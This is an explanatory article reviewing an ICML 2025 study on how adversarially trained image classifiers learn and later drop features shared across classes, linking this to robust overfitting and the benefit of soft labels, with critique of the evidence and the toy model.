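# Cross-class features in adversarial training: the ICML 2025 study by Zeming Wei, Yiwen Guo and Yisen Wang

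## What the paper set out to explain, and its hypothesis

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, such as automobile, truck and frog. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and someone who knows the network can usually make it give a wrong answer by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. The changed picture is called an *adversarial example*. The usual defence is *adversarial training*, in which the network learns from adversarial examples instead of clean pictures. Adversarial training helps a good deal but is far from a complete defence, and it behaves in ways that ordinary training does not.

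In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) propose a single explanation for two of these oddities. They argue that a network under adversarial training first learns features that several classes share, such as the wheels of automobiles and trucks, and that it later becomes easier to fool because it stops relying on them. Zeming Wei and Yisen Wang work at Peking University. Yiwen Guo, listed under that name on the preprint and as Steven Y. Guo in the conference proceedings, is an independent researcher. They presented the work in Vancouver in July 2025 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences.

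### Training against an attacker

For each picture, a classifier computes one score per class, the *logit*, and turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower a *loss*, a number that is large when the correct class gets a low probability. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside this procedure. For a training set of $N$ pictures, the aim becomes

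$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{L_1(\theta) + \dots + L_N(\theta)}{N}, \qquad L_i(\theta) = \max_{\delta_i}\ \ell(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i), y_i) \quad \text{with } \|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon$$

where $x_i$ is a picture, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta$ the network with parameters $\theta$, $\ell$ the loss, and $L_i$ the highest loss that an attacker can cause on that picture. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the change $\delta_i$ that raises the loss most without exceeding the *perturbation bound* $\epsilon$. The outer minimum is the defender's: choose parameters that keep the loss low even on those worst-case pictures. The loss on attacked pictures is the *robust loss*, and the share of attacked pictures that the network still gets right is its *robust accuracy*.

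The bound depends on how one measures the size of a change. The most common measure, the $\ell_\infty$ norm, is the largest change to any pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so $\epsilon = 8/255$ lets the attacker shift every value in the picture by up to 8 levels.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one small step:

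$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}(x,\epsilon)}\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(\theta; x^t, y))\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction of change that would raise the loss. The attacker moves every value by the same amount $\alpha$ in that direction. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value past the limit back to it, and the attacker computes a new gradient from the new picture. Wei and colleagues use ten steps of size $\epsilon/4$ in training, which is two levels per step when $\epsilon = 8/255$. Because the model's parameters keep changing, the attack has to be run again from the start each time a picture is used.

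An attacker who uses only gradients will probably not do much better than ten-step PGD. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, the final losses were all close together. Their network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, reached 46% robust accuracy against their strongest attacks.

### Two puzzles

Ordinary training can usually continue for a very long time without harm. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that continuing for so long does serious harm in adversarial training. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment at 8/255 and tracked the share of test pictures that the network got wrong under attack. This error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of each parameter update). It then rose to 51.4% by the end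 of training, even though the robust loss on the training pictures kept falling. They called this effect *robust overfitting*.

They found the same overfitting on other data. Between the best point in training and the end, robust test error rose from 39.0% to 45.6% on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and from 71.9% to 78.6% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5% at a bound of 4/255. Larger networks made fewer errors but showed the same gap. They also tried penalizing large weights, masking patches of the training pictures and blending pictures together. None of these beat early stopping, which means keeping the *best checkpoint*, the saved copy with the highest robust accuracy on held-out pictures. Early stopping avoids the damage but doesn't explain why it happens, and *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of robustness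 methods, still describes overfitting as a significant problem for adversarial training. When Wei and colleagues trained networks at bounds of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255, overfitting was mild at 2/255 and more severe at the larger bounds.

The other puzzle concerns labels. A *one-hot label* puts all the probability on the correct class: 1 for automobile, 0 for the other nine classes. A *soft label* leaves some probability for the others. The simplest way to make one is *label smoothing*, which, as Wu, Wang and Chen (2023), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, describe it, mixes the one-hot label with a uniform distribution. Truck and frog then get the same small share of an automobile's label. *Knowledge distillation* takes its soft labels from a second network, the teacher, so they can differ from picture to picture, and an automobile that looks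 rather like a truck can get a label with some truck in it. The student network's loss, in the version that Wei and colleagues consider, is

$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(\text{student}, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{student}/T,\ \text{teacher}/T)$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss against the one-hot label. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's output is from the teacher's on the same attacked picture. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms, and a temperature $T$ above 1 flattens both the student's and the teacher's probabilities.

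One-hot labels usually serve ordinary training well enough. In adversarial training, Wei and colleagues write, soft labels make a large difference, and they give as an example a rise from 41% to 48% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, citing Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*. That figure needs some care. The abstract of Chen and colleagues' paper reports gains in robust accuracy of only 0.22 to 2.03 percentage points, from distillation combined with averaging the network's weights over training. Results from Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, probably account for the difference:

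| Training on CIFAR-10, bound 8/255 | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels | 47.35% | 41.42% |
| Distillation, settings of Chen and colleagues | 48.76% | 46.33% |
| Distillation, tuned settings | 49.05% | 48.80% |

A jump from about 41% to about 48% makes sense only as a comparison between networks at the end of training, when the one-hot network has already overfitted. At the best checkpoint, soft labels add less than two points. Soft labels therefore help adversarial training mostly by preventing robust overfitting, so it is reasonable to look for one explanation of both the overfitting and the benefit of soft labels. The smaller gain at the best checkpoint still needs explaining.

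### Robust features and groups of classes

Wei and colleagues build their explanation on earlier work about what networks learn from data. A *feature* here is any pattern in the input that helps predict the class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, traced adversarial examples to *non-robust features*, patterns that predict the class well but are brittle and make no sense to people. A *robust feature* stays useful under attack. In one of their experiments, a network gained some robustness from ordinary training on pictures that contained only robust features. Tsipras and colleagues (2019) had used a similar distinction to study why making networks more robust tends to lower their ordinary accuracy. *Ignition Phase* (2025) treats the two papers together as the basis of the feature view.

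That view does not cover every attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes "adversarial bugs", adversarial examples that exploit blind spots in one particular network and do not draw directly on non-robust features in the data. Wei and colleagues do not need the view to cover these cases, however. They set non-robust features aside and divide robust features into *class-specific features*, which count towards only one class, and *cross-class features*, which count towards several.

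Wang had already studied how classes relate to one another inside robust networks, as a corresponding author of *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (Bai, Yan and colleagues, 2021). The researchers stripped the non-linear parts from trained networks by removing activation functions and batch normalisation and replacing maximum pooling with average pooling. This reduced each network to a single linear map from pixels to class scores, with one vector of weights per class. They then computed the cosine between each pair of class vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones.

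In adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, the classes formed two groups: the vehicles (airplane, automobile, ship and truck) and the six animals. The cosine between two classes was close to 1 within a group and close to −1 across groups. Ordinarily trained networks did not show this clear grouping, and neither kind of network was given labels for "vehicle" or "animal".

A linearised network only roughly approximates the original, so Bai and colleagues also measured the distances between the classes' average features in the original networks, and found similar groups. Successful attacks also tended to stay within these groups. An attacker could fairly easily make an adversarially trained network mistake one animal for another, but could almost never make it mistake a vehicle for an animal. Bai and colleagues then tried to strengthen the groups by adding a penalty that pulls together the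 network's outputs for classes in the same group. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a demanding set of standard attacks, rose from 46.58% to 47.21% at the best checkpoint and from 41.90% to 43.21% at the last. These small gains are some evidence that the grouping contributes to robustness and is more than a by-product of it.

Bai and colleagues mostly compared finished networks. Wei and colleagues tracked the sharing of features between classes throughout training, using their own measure, Class Attribution Similarity. The rise and later fall of this measure led them to their hypothesis.

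### The hypothesis, step by step

Among the classes automobile, truck and frog, wheels are a cross-class feature shared by automobiles and trucks. A rounded roof is specific to automobiles.

1. Early in adversarial training the robust loss is high, and both kinds of feature lower it. On a picture of an automobile, wheels raise the logits of automobile and truck together, which takes probability away from frog.
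2. Later the network gets most training automobiles right even under attack. Much of the remaining loss comes from the probability that it still gives to truck, and wheels keep that probability up. Since a one-hot label allows truck nothing at all, relying on wheels now has a cost.
3. The network can lower its training loss further by putting less weight on wheels and more on the roof, so training pushes it that way.
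4. On new pictures this is a bad trade. Wheels never helped to tell an automobile from a truck, but they did help to tell both from a frog. Without them the network depends on a few narrow cues, which an attacker can disturb, and robust test accuracy falls.
5. A soft label that leaves some probability for truck reduces the cost in step 2. The network keeps more of its cross-class features and overfits less.

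An example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. With the logits for automobile, truck and frog all at zero, each class has a probability of one third and the loss on an automobile is 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3). If wheels add 2 to the automobile and truck logits, the loss drops to 0.76, but wheels alone can never bring it below 0.69 because they raise both logits equally. To reduce the loss further, the network must also use the roof. Suppose one network adds 2 to both vehicle logits for wheels and another 2 to the automobile logit for the roof, so that automobile has a logit of 4, truck 2 and frog 0. Its loss is 0.14. A second network uses only the roof, which adds 4 to the automobile logit and leaves truck and frog at 0, for a loss of 0.04. Training with one-hot labels therefore favours the second network. But if an attacker hides the roof in a new picture, the first network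 still gives frog a probability of only 6%, while the second gives each class a probability of one third.

If the label is instead 90% automobile and 10% truck, as a good teacher might give, the network that uses wheels now has the lower loss, 0.34 against 0.44 for the roof-only network. Label smoothing, with 5% each for truck and frog, gives the two networks nearly the same loss, about 0.44. In this toy case, smoothing removes most of the penalty for using wheels, but only a label that reflects the similarity between automobiles and trucks rewards using them. This fits the argument of Wei and colleagues that a teacher helps by capturing cross-class features and passing them on in more precise labels.

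The hypothesis must explain why long ordinary training seldom does much harm, even though it too uses one-hot labels and drives the loss very low. Wei, Guo and Wang argue that ordinarily trained networks use few cross-class features to begin with, so they have few to lose. They also argue that a larger attack bound makes these features harder to keep, which they prove for a simplified model. This would explain why overfitting is mild at 2/255.

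The timing of overfitting is harder to explain. Rice and colleagues found that it starts soon after the first cut in the learning rate, and that gentler schedules smooth the curve without removing the effect. The hypothesis gives the learning rate no role of its own. Presumably the cut matters because it lets the training loss fall quickly to the level at which cross-class features hinder further reduction, but Wei and colleagues do not say what that level is.

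Wei, Guo and Wang add that in the late stage the network memorises training pictures along with their adversarial versions, which also lowers the training loss. Memorisation could widen the gap between training and test accuracy even if the network kept its cross-class features. The hypothesis therefore explains robust overfitting only if losing those features causes some of it. If a network merely happens to lose them while it memorises, their loss would be a symptom of overfitting, and restoring them would not necessarily fix it.

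## Measurements on trained networks

To test their hypothesis, Wei and colleagues measured how much a network relies on features that its classes share. They calculated this measure from the network's last layer, which turns features into class scores, and compared it at different points in training.

### Class Attribution Similarity

Write $g_1(x), \dots, g_n(x)$ for the feature values that reach the last layer for a picture $x$, and $W[i,j]$ for the weight that connects feature $j$ to class $i$. The logit of class $i$ is the sum of the products $g_j(x)W[i,j]$, and each product is one feature's contribution to that score. The *attribution vector* lists these contributions:

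$$A_i(x) = \big(g_1(x)W[i,1],\ \dots,\ g_n(x)W[i,n]\big)$$

Wei and colleagues attack every test picture and compute the attribution vector for its true class. They use attacked pictures because the hypothesis concerns robust features. They then average the vectors within each class, which leaves one vector $A_i$ for automobiles, one for trucks and so on, and take the cosine between each pair of classes:

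$$C[i,j] = \frac{A_i \cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|_2\,\|A_j\|_2}$$

The cosine is high when much the same features raise both scores, and near zero when the scores come from different features. *Class Attribution Similarity* (CAS) adds up the positive cosines between different classes:

$$\mathrm{CAS}(C) = \sum_{i \ne j} \max(C[i,j],\, 0)$$

The negative cosines, which CAS leaves out, are small.

Here is an example with invented numbers, for a network at two points in training:

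| Average attribution vector | Wheels | Rounded roof | Cargo bed | Bulging eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile, earlier | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Truck, earlier | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Automobile, later | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Truck, later | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Frog, both times | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Every class has an average logit of 4 both times, so the scores alone would show no change. But the cosine between automobile and truck falls from 4/8 = 0.5 to 1/10 = 0.1, while the cosines with frog stay at zero. CAS counts each pair twice, so it falls from 1.0 to 0.2, out of a possible 6.

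Ten classes form 90 ordered pairs, so the maximum CAS is 90, and a CAS of 25.6 means an average similarity of about 0.28 per pair. The similarity probably isn't spread evenly. If all of it lay within the two groups that Bai and colleagues found, vehicles and animals, it would average about 0.61 over 42 pairs.

A "feature" in this calculation is one of the numbers that enter the last layer, and it may not correspond to wheels or anything else with a name. CAS would also count a feature that supported all ten classes equally, although such a feature would not help distinguish them.

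### The rise and fall of CAS

For their main run, Wei and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training set). They cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 108. Several pairs of classes already had clearly similar attribution vectors at epoch 70. The similarities were stronger at epoch 108 and much weaker at the end of training.

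They also trained networks at two bounds beyond the usual 8/255:

| Measure and checkpoint | Bound 8/255 | Bound 12/255 | Bound 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAS, epoch 10 | 16.7 | 15.6 | 14.4 |
| CAS, best checkpoint | 25.6 | 18.9 | 17.5 |
| CAS, last checkpoint | 9.0 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| Robust accuracy, epoch 10 | 36.9% | 29.8% | 23.8% |
| Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | 47.8% | 38.7% | 31.3% |
| Robust accuracy, last checkpoint | 42.5% | 34.1% | 28.1% |

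At each bound, CAS and robust accuracy both rise until the best checkpoint and then fall, as the hypothesis predicts. At 8/255, the average similarity between classes drops from about 0.28 to 0.10.

CAS is a poor guide to robustness in other comparisons, though. At every bound, the last checkpoint has a much lower CAS than epoch 10 but a higher robust accuracy. At 8/255, for example, the last checkpoint has a CAS of 9.0 and a robust accuracy of 42.5%, compared with 16.7 and 36.9% at epoch 10. This is consistent with the hypothesis, which holds that class-specific features also help and that a network has learned few of them by epoch 10. But then a fall in CAS predicts a fall in accuracy only if nothing else important changes, and between the best and last checkpoints the network is also memorising its training pictures.

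The last checkpoints at the three bounds have nearly the same CAS, from 8.4 to 9.0, but their robust accuracy ranges from 28.1% to 42.5%. This is weaker evidence against CAS because each network was presumably attacked at its own training bound, so accuracy would differ even if all three used the same features.

Robust overfitting gets worse as the bound grows to 8/255, but earlier studies found that it eases at still larger bounds. Wei and colleagues included the large bounds to explain this apparent exception. They argue that a very strong attacker makes shared features hard to learn in the first place, so the network has fewer to lose later. The table is consistent with this explanation. As the bound grows, the drop from best to last shrinks from 16.6 to 10.2 to 9.1 for CAS and from 5.3 to 4.6 to 3.2 points for robust accuracy.

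However, the exception is slight in these numbers, with losses of about 11%, 12% and 10% of the best accuracy. The explanation also allows a larger bound either to worsen overfitting by making shared features harder to keep, or to reduce it by making them harder to learn. Without a way to predict when one effect outweighs the other, the explanation would fit almost any pattern of overfitting across bounds.

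### Other data, attacks and networks

Wei and colleagues subtracted the last checkpoint's cosine matrix from the best checkpoint's at several perturbation bounds up to 8/255. The two matrices hardly differed at 2/255, where there is little overfitting, and the difference grew with the bound.

CAS also fell between the best and last checkpoints on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. It fell on CIFAR-10 too when the attacker was limited by the $\ell_2$ norm, which measures the overall size of a change. The same happened with DeiT-Ti, a small vision transformer. Transformers process a picture as a sequence of patches, a design quite different from that of PreActResNet-18, so the pattern is unlikely to be specific to one type of network.

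Averaging within classes could hide a lot of variation, so Wei and colleagues also compared individual images. For each image in one class, they found the image in the other class with the most similar attribution vector, and averaged these similarities. This version of CAS also fell from the best checkpoint to the last, under both $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ attacks.

When they averaged over all pairs of pictures instead, the similarities stayed near zero throughout training. They attributed this to the high variance among pictures, which is plausible, and set the measure aside. Suppose the class average accounts for a tenth of the squared length of a typical attribution vector, and the rest varies from picture to picture in unrelated ways. Two classes whose averages have a cosine of 0.5 would then have an average cosine of only 0.05 between individual pictures. But in that case the shared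 features that CAS detects contribute little to the scores of most pictures, so it is less obvious that losing them would lower robust accuracy by five points. The best-match version doesn't settle this, because the closest of the thousand test pictures in a CIFAR-10 class will look fairly similar partly by chance.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training is slow mainly because each attack takes repeated steps. Fast adversarial training takes a single large step instead, but sometimes its robust accuracy on test images abruptly collapses to nearly zero after a certain epoch. Researchers call this *catastrophic overfitting* to distinguish it from robust overfitting, where the decline is gradual.

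Wei and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10. CAS rose between epoch 10 and the best checkpoint, then fell to 2.1 after catastrophic overfitting set in. They conclude that forgetting shared features is an underlying mechanism of this failure too.

The CAS may be low simply because the attacks now succeed. In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that when an attack fools an ordinarily trained network, the picture's features jump from the average for the true class to close to the direction of the average for a wrong class. If the same happens after catastrophic overfitting, the attribution vector of an attacked automobile is the weights for automobile multiplied by features typical of, say, a frog. An average of such vectors reveals little about how the network recognises automobiles.

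This problem is much smaller in the main run. The network misclassified 52% of attacked test pictures at the best checkpoint and 58% at the last. At epoch 10 it misclassified 63%, but CAS was still 16.7, so errors alone cannot explain the later fall to 9.0.

*Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) reports that during catastrophic overfitting, the early layers distort sooner and more severely than the later ones. CAS depends only on the last layer's weights and the features that reach it, so a fall in CAS could be a late effect of distortion in the early layers.

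### Heat maps and ordinary training

CAS does not show what the shared features look like, so Wei and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the regions that contribute most to a class's score. They chose six attacked pictures that the best checkpoint classified correctly and the last checkpoint misclassified. On an automobile, the best checkpoint's heat map covered most of the car, including the wheels, while the last checkpoint's covered only the rounded roof. In the other pictures, the last checkpoint also relied on a small distinctive part, such as a horse's mane, a frog's eyes or a deer's antlers.

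These pictures illustrate the hypothesis well but are weak evidence for it. Since the last checkpoint misclassifies all of them, its heat map for the true class will probably look poor whatever the reason for the mistake. A fairer comparison would include pictures that only the last checkpoint gets right and count how often the highlighted region shrinks. A heat map also shows only where a feature is, not whether the network uses the same feature to recognize trucks. Wei and colleagues give further examples in an appendix, where they acknowledge that not all pictures have features this easy to interpret and that what networks learn does not always match human intuition.

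Some independent evidence suggests that using more of the image helps. *AGAIN Adversarial Training With Attribution Span Enlargement and Hybrid Feature* (2023) describes a training method that locates the regions supporting the true label and those supporting a false one, and mixes them so that the network uses a larger area. Accuracy improved on both clean and attacked images. The method also blends feature statistics to make the features more diverse, so the larger area may not explain all of the improvement. A larger area can contain more class-specific features as well as more shared ones.

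The hypothesis also predicts no comparable loss of shared features in ordinary training. Wei and colleagues trained a network on clean images and measured CAS at epochs 50, 100, 150 and 200. The score changed little, especially over the last 50 epochs, which fits the lack of serious overfitting in ordinary training.

Wei, Guo and Wang also report that CAS is much lower after ordinary training than after adversarial training, where they describe it as generally above 20. However, only one of the nine values in their table exceeds 20, the one for the best checkpoint at 8/255, and the values for the last checkpoints are all near 9. They also measured the ordinary network on clean images and the robust networks on attacked ones. The claim that robust networks share more features across classes therefore has the strongest support at their best checkpoints. Bai and colleagues found a similar contrast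 with a different method.

### Cause or symptom

In a summary for general readers, Wei and colleagues write that increasing reliance on class-specific features leads to robust overfitting. Their measurements with one-hot labels show that the two occur together. None of these experiments adds or removes shared features while keeping the rest of training the same, so something else could be causing both.

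The cut in learning rate could raise robust accuracy and CAS together for a short time without either affecting the other. Wei and colleagues cut the rate at epoch 100, robust accuracy peaked at epoch 108, and of the matrices they published at regular intervals, the one for epoch 110 shows the most similarity between classes. Every smoother schedule that Rice and colleagues tried reached a lower peak in robust accuracy. Training with a smooth schedule would help to test this explanation by showing whether accuracy and CAS still peak together without a sudden cut.

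A low training loss could also explain the fall in CAS. Su and colleagues trained the same type of network at the same bound and cut the learning rate at the same epochs, but trained for 400 epochs instead of 200. As the robust training loss approached zero, the features of each class gathered around their average. The class averages, measured from their common centre, moved apart until every pair was separated by the same angle, the widest possible for that number of classes. With ten classes, the cosine between any two averages approaches −1/9. In this arrangement, called *neural collapse*, the average for automobiles is as far from the average for trucks as from the average for frogs.

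Neural collapse would probably lower CAS, but it does not determine the exact value, because CAS compares attribution vectors rather than the features themselves. Neural collapse also happens in ordinary training, where it does little visible harm. The fall in CAS could therefore reflect only how closely the network has fitted its training images.

This account also has a gap, because Su and colleagues found collapse on training images but not test images, while Wei and colleagues measured CAS only on test images. Measuring CAS on attacked training images would help test both explanations. The hypothesis implies that CAS should fall there too, because the pressure to drop shared features comes from the training loss.

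TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, would make a good test case. It trains on clean pictures and adds a penalty when an attack changes the network's output. Su and colleagues found that TRADES produces no neural collapse, even when both parts of its loss approach zero, but still overfits. When Rice and colleagues trained a larger network with TRADES, its robust test error rose from 44.1% at the best checkpoint to 50.6% at the end. Overfitting therefore doesn't require the classes to become fully separated. If CAS also stayed high under TRADES while robust accuracy fell, the loss of shared features could not have caused that drop.

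Two groups have manipulated more directly how similar the classes are, though neither measured CAS. Bai and colleagues used a penalty to pull related classes together, which raised robust accuracy slightly but had an inconsistent effect on overfitting. The drop in robust accuracy from the best checkpoint to the last shrank from 4.7 to 4.0 points under AutoAttack, but grew from 3.6 to 4.8 under a 20-step PGD attack. Encouraging similarity between classes seems to help somewhat without stopping the decline. However, the penalty acts on the network's outputs, and a network could satisfy it without keeping its shared features.

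Singh, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025), in *Nearest Neighbor Projection Removal Adversarial Training*, take the opposite approach because they regard overlap between classes as a weakness that attackers exploit. Their method is meant to remove from each picture's features whatever they share with the nearest picture of another class. On CIFAR-10, adding it to an existing training method called MART raised robust accuracy from 54.0% to 54.8% under PGD and from 47.5% to 49.1% under AutoAttack, whereas removing shared features should have lowered it if those features help.

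The published formula does not remove them, however. For a picture's vector $z$ and its nearest neighbour's vector $z^*$, the corrected vector is

$$\tilde{z} = z - \lambda\,\frac{\langle z, z^* \rangle}{\|z\|^2}\, z$$

This subtracts a multiple of $z$ from $z$, so it only changes the vector's length. Removing the overlap would require subtracting a multiple of $z^*$. With the chosen $\lambda = 0.001$, the length changes by only about 0.1% when the two vectors are similar. Singh and colleagues report that classes were better separated after training with their method, but unless their code differs from the formula, the gains are not evidence that shared features are harmful.

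A more decisive experiment would be to continue training with one-hot labels past the best checkpoint, using a penalty to keep the cosine matrix $C$ from changing. If robust accuracy still fell by about five points, the loss of shared features would be a symptom of the drop rather than its cause.

### Larger networks

The largest network Wei and colleagues tested was PreActResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters. They also tested DeiT-Ti, which has about half as many. Today's most robust image classifiers are many times larger than either. Robust overfitting also occurs in bigger networks. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) compares PreActResNet-18 with WideResNet-34-10, which has about 46 million parameters. In both, robust accuracy dropped substantially after the learning-rate cut at epoch 100. CAS would probably fall in the larger network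 too, but this has not been measured.

The expectation is weaker for the best models, because many of them also train on large numbers of synthetic images. With so much extra data, the training loss may never get low enough for features shared between classes to become a hindrance.

The same 2023 study offers another way to test the hypothesis at a larger scale. Its training method limits how far the weights move late in training, and with it, robust accuracy did not drop between the best and last checkpoints in either network. If CAS still fell in those networks, losing shared features would not be enough to cause robust overfitting.

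## The mathematical model and what it proves

In a trained network, it is hard to separate the features that classes share from everything else the network has learned. Wei and colleagues therefore also built a small mathematical model that gives shared features and other features separate weights. They use it to argue that training against a strong attack drops shared features, even though these features help resist the attack, and that soft labels preserve them. The proof that training drops them is sound, but in the model this happens only where shared features no longer improve accuracy. The result about soft labels depends on an unusual loss function.

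### Three classes and six features

The model has three classes. Each class has one exclusive feature ($E_1$, $E_2$ or $E_3$), and each pair of classes has one shared feature ($S_{12}$, $S_{13}$ or $S_{23}$). In a picture of class 1, the features $E_1$, $S_{12}$ and $S_{13}$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the other three features are zero. The model needs at least three classes because, with only two, a shared feature would raise both logits equally and could not affect the prediction.

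The classifier is linear. Because the classes are symmetric, it needs only two weights, $w_1$ for exclusive features and $w_2$ for shared ones, neither of which may be negative:

$$f_1 = w_1E_1 + w_2(S_{12}+S_{13}),\quad f_2 = w_1E_2 + w_2(S_{12}+S_{23}),\quad f_3 = w_1E_3 + w_2(S_{13}+S_{23})$$

The attacker may shift every feature by up to $\epsilon$, which must be less than $\mu/2$. This $\epsilon$ limits changes to features, so its values are not comparable with pixel bounds such as 8/255. The loss on an attacked picture of class 1 is $\max(f_2, f_3) - f_1$, the larger wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit. Training minimizes the average of this loss plus a penalty on large weights, $\frac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$. Without the penalty, no weights would be best, since doubling a useful weight would always double its benefit.

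### Why training gives shared features less weight

The attacker's best move is to lower the three features that a picture of class 1 has and raise the three that it lacks, all by $\epsilon$. The true class then leads its rivals by

$$f_1 - f_2 = w_1(E_1 - 2\epsilon) + w_2(S_{13} - 2\epsilon)$$
$$f_1 - f_3 = w_1(E_1 - 2\epsilon) + w_2(S_{12} - 2\epsilon)$$

The feature that classes 1 and 2 share, $S_{12}$, raises both of their logits, so it cancels out of the first line and helps only against class 3. Similarly, $S_{13}$ helps only against class 2.

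The loss depends on whichever rival is stronger. If $S_{12}$ happens to be large in a particular picture, class 2 is the stronger rival, and only the smaller feature, $S_{13}$, helps to beat it. Shared features therefore always contribute the smaller of two noisy values. On average, the smaller of two independent normal draws lies $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ below their mean, or about $0.56\sigma$. The average loss is thus

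$$-(\mu - 2\epsilon)\,w_1 - \left(\mu - 2\epsilon - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right)w_2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$$

and the weights that minimize it are

$$w_1 = \frac{\mu - 2\epsilon}{\lambda}, \qquad w_2 = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\mu - 2\epsilon - \sigma/\sqrt{\pi}}{\lambda}\right)$$

This gives Theorem 1. The weight on shared features is positive while $\epsilon$ is below $\epsilon_0 = \frac{1}{2}(\mu - \sigma/\sqrt{\pi})$ and zero above it, whereas the weight on exclusive features stays positive until $\epsilon$ reaches $\mu/2$. Wei and colleagues assume $\sigma < \sqrt{\pi}\mu$, which makes $\epsilon_0$ positive.

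With $\mu = 1$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, the threshold $\epsilon_0$ is about 0.359. The table below also gives the model's Class Attribution Similarity, which works out as $6w_2^2/(w_1^2 + 2w_2^2)$:

| Bound $\epsilon$ | $w_1$ (exclusive) | $w_2$ (shared) | CAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.718 | 1.52 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.318 | 1.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The model is a clear account of how a robust loss with one-hot labels can penalize shared features. An attack subtracts the same $2\epsilon$ from the advantage that a shared or a class-specific feature gives the correct class. Shared features start with a smaller advantage because they also raise the score of the strongest rival class, so they become useless first as $\epsilon$ grows.

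The reason differs somewhat from the one in the hypothesis, though, where raising a rival's logit is harmful in itself. In the model, a shared feature always raises a rival's logit, but this does no harm without noise ($\sigma = 0$). The two weights are then equal at every bound, because each rival has only one of the true class's two shared features, and the other separates the true class from that rival as well as an exclusive feature would.

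The first row of the table also fits the hypothesis poorly. With a bound of zero, which is ordinary training, the model gives shared features their largest weight, both absolutely and relative to exclusive features. But Wei and colleagues found that ordinarily trained networks share fewer features than adversarially trained ones. The mismatch probably arises because the model contains only robust features. A real network in ordinary training can also use non-robust ones, so it may rely less on features such as wheels.

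The penalty may matter less with more classes. Wei and colleagues extend the model to more features per class but not beyond three classes. With ten classes and one feature shared by each pair, each class would have nine shared features. Any other class would have only one of those nine, leaving eight to tell the two apart. The same calculation puts the threshold for shared features at about 0.454 instead of 0.359, much closer to the 0.5 at which exclusive features also become worthless. Features shared by larger groups, such as all vehicles, would behave differently.

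Adversarial training can also fail to learn useful features that are not shared between classes. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) analyses a simplified model in which a network has already learned one feature of a class and could learn a second. Learning the second feature always lowers the error on clean training pictures, but under some conditions it raises the error on attacked ones, so adversarial training does not favour learning it.

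### Whether shared features help under attack

The hypothesis also requires that dropping shared features makes the network less robust. Theorem 2 addresses this by showing that, with $w_1$ fixed, the probability that the true class beats a rival under attack increases as $w_2$ rises from zero to $w_1$. Wei and colleagues conclude that some weight on shared features is always better for robust classification than none.

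Their proof considers one rival at a time. Write $t = w_2/w_1$ for the relative weight on shared features. The lead over class 2 is then proportional to $(E_1 - 2\epsilon) + t(S_{13} - 2\epsilon)$, the sum of two independent normal variables, and it is positive with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{(1+t)(\mu - 2\epsilon)}{\sigma\sqrt{1+t^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This increases until $t = 1$ because a second independent clue partly averages out the noise in the first.

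But a classifier has to beat both rivals on the same picture. Wei and colleagues do not calculate that probability, although it follows directly from their model. It is

$$P\big(A + t\min(B_2, B_3) > 0\big)$$

where $A$, $B_2$ and $B_3$ are independent normal variables with mean $\mu - 2\epsilon$ and variance $\sigma^2$. With the same numbers as before:

| Bound $\epsilon$ | Weight on shared features | Beats one given rival | Beats both rivals |
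|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | none ($t = 0$) | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| 0.2 | equal ($t = 1$) | 95.5% | 92.1% |
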